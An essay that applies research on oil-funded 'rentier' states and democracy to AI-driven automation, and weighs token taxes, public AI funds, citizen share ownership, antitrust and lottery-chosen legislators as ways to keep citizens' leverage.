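People hide income and resist tax collectors, so a ruler who needs their money does better with their cooperation. In medieval and early modern Europe, kings who wanted taxes for wars often had to summon assemblies and offer something in return, and Peters's account of serfdom describes nobles making the same kind of bargain. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid such bargains. Scholars of the Middle East summed up the argument by reversing the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

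Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, distinguishes several ways oil could protect a ruler. Oil revenue lets the government keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It also pays for jobs and favours that keep people content, and lets the government crowd out independent business groups and associations that might otherwise organise against it. If all this fails, the money pays for soldiers and police.

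Kuwait and Qatar fit the argument well. Before oil, their rulers relied on merchants for much of their income and had to consult them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants.

However, taxing people does not always give them a say in government. John Waterbury, another political scientist whom Ross quotes, argues that heavy taxes in the Middle East have provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, when oil revenue fell, and it still has no elected parliament. Being taxed gives people power only if they can refuse to pay or can punish the government in some other way.

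### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 10, and checked whether its oil, gas and coal exports as a share of its economy predicted its score five years later. He allowed for its earlier score, income per person, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on these exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

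Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private owners instead of the state.

The evidence that taxes explain the pattern is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link with taxes disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Allowing for government spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by 7%, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6%, which left most of the effect unexplained.

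His main result also came largely from comparing different countries. A footnote mentions that when he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. This matters because oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. For example, a country with weak courts and few industries might be both undemocratic and reliant on extracting natural resources.

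Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that resource income went with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also ran statistical tests, the largest covering 163 countries, and found no sign that oil hindered democracy.

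Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster. Looking only at oil states hides this. Second, oil could not have had the same effect throughout two centuries, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced a significant amount of it. The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year:

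| | Countries with little or no oil | Countries producing over $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If dictatorships' yearly chances of becoming democracies after 1980 held for twenty years, about 53% of those without oil would become democracies, compared with 27% of those with it. For dictatorships producing more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly chance was only 0.74%.

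Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments took control of the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies ran most of the developing world's oil industry and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Dictators who controlled this money were better able to survive the wave of democratic change in the 1980s and 1990s.

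This explanation is plausible but unproven. Andersen and Ross say that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, and oil prices also soared in the 1970s. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year in which they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if they assume 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984.

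Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general pattern. They find that oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, while those in Africa and Southeast Asia had mixed results. In their view, the resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. The comparison includes the small Gulf monarchies that survived as separate countries but omits others nearby, such as the sultanates around Aden, that were absorbed into larger states.

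On either reading, oil money mostly helps existing dictatorships last. There is much less evidence that it destroys democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) finds that sudden increases in resource income leave the political system of democracies unchanged. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. But most rich democracies with oil have kept taxing work heavily, so they don't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed to.

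### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, long before oil companies found its first large field in 1969. Its parliament, courts, unions and tax offices were already working when the oil money arrived. The government took most of the profits through high taxes and a state oil company, and since 1996 it has saved them in a fund that invests only abroad. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

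Norwegian politicians agreed in 2001 to spend only the fund's expected long-run return, which they now put at 3% a year. The fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget, and Norwegians pay for most of the rest through some of the highest taxes in the world. Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can manage a great deal of money that nobody earned by working, but because its government still taxes its voters, it doesn't show that they would keep control of one that didn't.

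Gulf citizens generally pay no personal income tax. Their governments provide free health care and schooling, and often cheap housing and well-paid government jobs. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on jobs, housing and benefits. These rulers do not need most citizens' labour or taxes, but they look after them anyway, at least partly to prevent unrest. This fits badly with the intelligence curse, the idea that the powerful will stop spending on people who are not productive.

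The Gulf evidence fits even worse with the idea that being needed makes people powerful. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but a comfortable living comes with citizenship, not labour. Foreigners have far fewer rights than citizens, and for decades many could not change jobs without their employer's permission.

But a ruler can take away what citizens have no power to defend. Kuwait had the Gulf's most assertive parliament, which questioned ministers and blocked laws even though its voters paid no income tax. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government then stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. This put their jobs, pensions and benefits at risk, and they could not appeal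 to parliament because it had been dissolved.

### Are most people in oil states poor?

Irwin and colleagues give a bleaker account of rentier states. They say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because governments funded by oil have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries, meaning that national income is above roughly $14,000 per person. Saudi Arabia's is at least twice that. These averages hide inequality, but they also include millions of poorly paid foreign workers, so citizens' average income is probably higher still.

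The description does fit Venezuela, where a 2021 survey by local universities found that about three-quarters of people lived in extreme poverty. Venezuela was one of the richest countries in Latin America for much of the twentieth century, and for four decades it was a democracy financed partly by oil. Its economy shrank by about three-quarters after 2013, following years of mismanagement and falling oil production, and American sanctions made the decline worse.

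Some oil states are poor because they have little oil per person. Nigeria produces about two barrels per person a year, and Saudi Arabia about ninety. At $75 a barrel, Nigeria's oil is worth some $170 a year per Nigerian, before production costs. Even a government that cared deeply about its people could not make them rich on that amount.

Comparisons of mineral-rich countries support the same conclusion. Matata Ponyo Mapon and Tsasa (2019), in *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles*, contrast three rich countries (Australia, Canada and Chile) with three poor ones (Liberia, Niger and the Democratic Republic of Congo), all of which have large natural resources. Incomes vary just as widely among countries without such resources. From 1960 to 2018, Japan's average income per person was about sixty times Nepal's.

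The Gulf monarchies are therefore a better warning about AI than a scenario of widespread poverty. If AI made a country extremely rich, the government could afford to keep its citizens comfortable without giving them any control over it.

### How AI differs from oil

When governments nationalised oil in the 1970s, foreign companies could not take the wells with them. AI is easier to move. A company can serve customers in one country from data centres in another, and record its profits wherever taxes are lowest. Nearly all leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most countries have none to nationalise. Their governments would be in much the same position as those of oil-producing countries before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit, but they would have less to seize.

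In Andersen and Ross's data, oil did not hinder democracy in that earlier period, but governments could still tax their citizens' work then. After broad automation, governments might lose that revenue without gaining control of the new profits. A government with no money is of limited use to voters, even if it depends on them.

An oil monarch receives oil revenue directly, but in the countries where the AI companies are based, such as the United States, the government would have to tax the companies' private owners. Those owners could bargain with the government much as Poland's nobles did with their king.

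Carvalho thinks even taxing the owners might become difficult. A family that owns a car factory sells cars, buys food and hires gardeners, and the government can tax each of these transactions. If the family used the factory to make robots that grew its food and tended its garden, those transactions would disappear. The government could still tax the family's land and machines, but it would have to find and value them.

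AI could also do government work, which oil cannot. Gulf rulers do not depend on their citizens' taxes, but they still need officials. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, and a ruler who lost the loyalty of his clerks, teachers and police would be in trouble. If AI replaced both taxpayers and officials, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a government could depend on its people less than any oil monarchy does now.

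### A tax on the use of AI

Most proposals for dealing with these problems would move money from the owners of AI to everyone else. To replace the leverage that people had as workers, a proposal would also have to be hard for the owners or the government to reverse.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies usually count to measure and bill the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged. The government of the customer's country would collect the tax, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres or headquarters. This would help countries that use AI but have no large AI companies.

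Collecting the tax means counting tokens, and companies would have a reason to report too few. Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud providers that run the models to check the counts, without seeing how the models work. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model, an idea they borrow from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers would escape all these checks, so Irwin and colleagues also suggest an international register of advanced chips.

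The tax would not come close to replacing taxes on work. American income and payroll taxes raised about $4.4 trillion in 2025. A 10% tax would need $44 trillion of AI sales to raise as much, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. Sales taxes normally have such an exemption, but here it would cover much of the AI that replaces workers.

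Any later legislature could repeal the tax, and another country could force it to do so. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed large digital companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over such a tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to coerce.

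A tax on what people buy gives the government some reason to care whether they have money to spend, but people who lived on government payments could not put much pressure on it by buying less.

In late 2026 the token tax is still mainly a research topic. Irwin and colleagues describe both the outside checks and the standard rates as unsolved problems, so for now a government would have to rely on inspecting the models, which companies would resist more than any other method.

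### A public fund for AI profits

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. The New Republic reports that his plan would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend.

The payments would be small unless these companies came to dominate the economy. If the companies were worth $10 trillion, the fund's stake would be worth $5 trillion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each of about 340 million Americans less than $600. At the same rate, paying each person $10,000 would require a fund of about $85 trillion. The plan would therefore protect people best if a few companies took most of the country's income, which is the outcome people have most reason to fear.

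Public ownership also carries a political risk. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder democracy when governments, rather than private companies, captured the profits. A government that owned half of the AI industry could pay for police, officials and dividends without needing citizens' taxes. The fund might also give it enough shareholder votes to choose who ran the companies. A president who controlled those votes could reward friendly executives and remove those who refused to help him.

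Norway limits this danger by investing its fund abroad, so that the government does not use it to run companies at home. An American fund could not do this if its purpose were to own American AI companies. It could give up its voting rights, or have a board whose members no president could dismiss, but Congress could change these rules too.

A public dividend can be cut, as Alaska's has been. The state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, halved the dividend because the state was short of money. The following year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on each year's budget, like other spending. Voters then elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised a much larger payment. He could not persuade the legislature to pay it every year, and in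 2025 each resident got only $1,000.

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and its government now relies on the Permanent Fund for much of its budget, so it competes with residents for the fund's earnings. Residents can still vote, which has preserved the dividend, but they have no income tax payments to withhold when politicians reduce it.

Sanders's fund had not become law by late 2026, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. If it passed, the owners would probably argue in court that the constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. But some Republicans have accepted another form of public ownership. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without promising citizens any dividend. The government can therefore own part of a company without giving the public money or control.

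### Shares that people own themselves

Citizens could also own the shares directly. Autor and Kausik suggest that if automation raises wages, workers could use the extra money to buy capital, but warn that democracies may become less stable if workers own little capital. The richest tenth of American households now own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. People whose wages were falling could not easily catch up, so the government would probably have to give them shares or help them buy some while their labour still had value.

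Suppose AI companies earn $100, half of which belongs to the public. A fund could receive the $50, pay $30 to citizens and leave $20 for the government. If citizens owned the shares themselves and the government taxed their $50 at 40%, the split would be the same. But the government could keep more of the fund's money by paying out less, whereas to take more from shareholders it would have to pass a tax increase, which they would all notice.

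Direct ownership therefore keeps some of the old bargain over taxes. The advantage shrinks if companies deduct the tax before paying the dividend, as employers do with wages, because people then cannot refuse to pay. Shareholders also cannot halt production by striking, as workers can, because the machines keep running when a small shareholder sells.

A future government would find it harder to take shares from millions of owners than to cut benefits, since courts usually protect property more strongly. The greater danger is that people would sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them in investment funds that collapsed. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people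 who urgently needed money would press the government to lift it.

The New Republic supports broad ownership partly because a cheque cannot replace the identity people got from their work. But it argues that displaced workers are badly placed to demand a share, because their professions are shrinking before they can organise. Chueri and Törnberg found that few legislators are offering them a share.

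### Limiting the owners' power

Carvalho would try to stop the owners of AI from becoming powerful enough to undo everything else. He wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to prevent private companies from gaining the power of kings. For decades they have mainly asked whether a merger would harm consumers. He wants them to also consider how much of the whole economy one person or company controls.

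He gives an example of why market shares are not enough. An investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of each of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those does the same with ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls businesses worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about $90 billion of their value, and no single market has to look concentrated for this to happen.

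Keeping the companies separate would make a government less dependent on any one of them. But it would not give ordinary people any income, and the separation would last only as long as the authorities enforced it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law. Separated companies can also merge again. The US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, creating seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, one of the seven had bought AT&T and three of the other six.

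Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers to resist such a policy, and thinks citizens may need help from a sympathetic part of the elite. He therefore also proposes filling some seats in the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens filled its council and many countries choose juries. Members chosen this way would not need donors, and most would come from families that worked for a living. They would know less about legislation than professional politicians, but he argues that this would matter less once AI could supply expertise.

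Suppose a legislature has 100 seats and fills 25 of them by lot. If none of those 25 members will support a law that the AI companies want, the companies need 51 of the 75 elected members, or 68%, instead of a bare majority. This protection would weaken if the companies could offer members well-paid jobs after their terms ended, especially if other jobs were scarce.

Elected politicians would have to give up some of their seats to create such a system, and they could take those seats back unless the constitution prevented it. So far, governments have mostly asked randomly chosen citizens for advice. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them.

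Athens filled most public offices by lottery for well over a century, and its citizens defended the system both times rich Athenians overthrew it. Macedonia defeated the city in 322 BC, put a garrison in its port and took political rights away from thousands of its poorer citizens.
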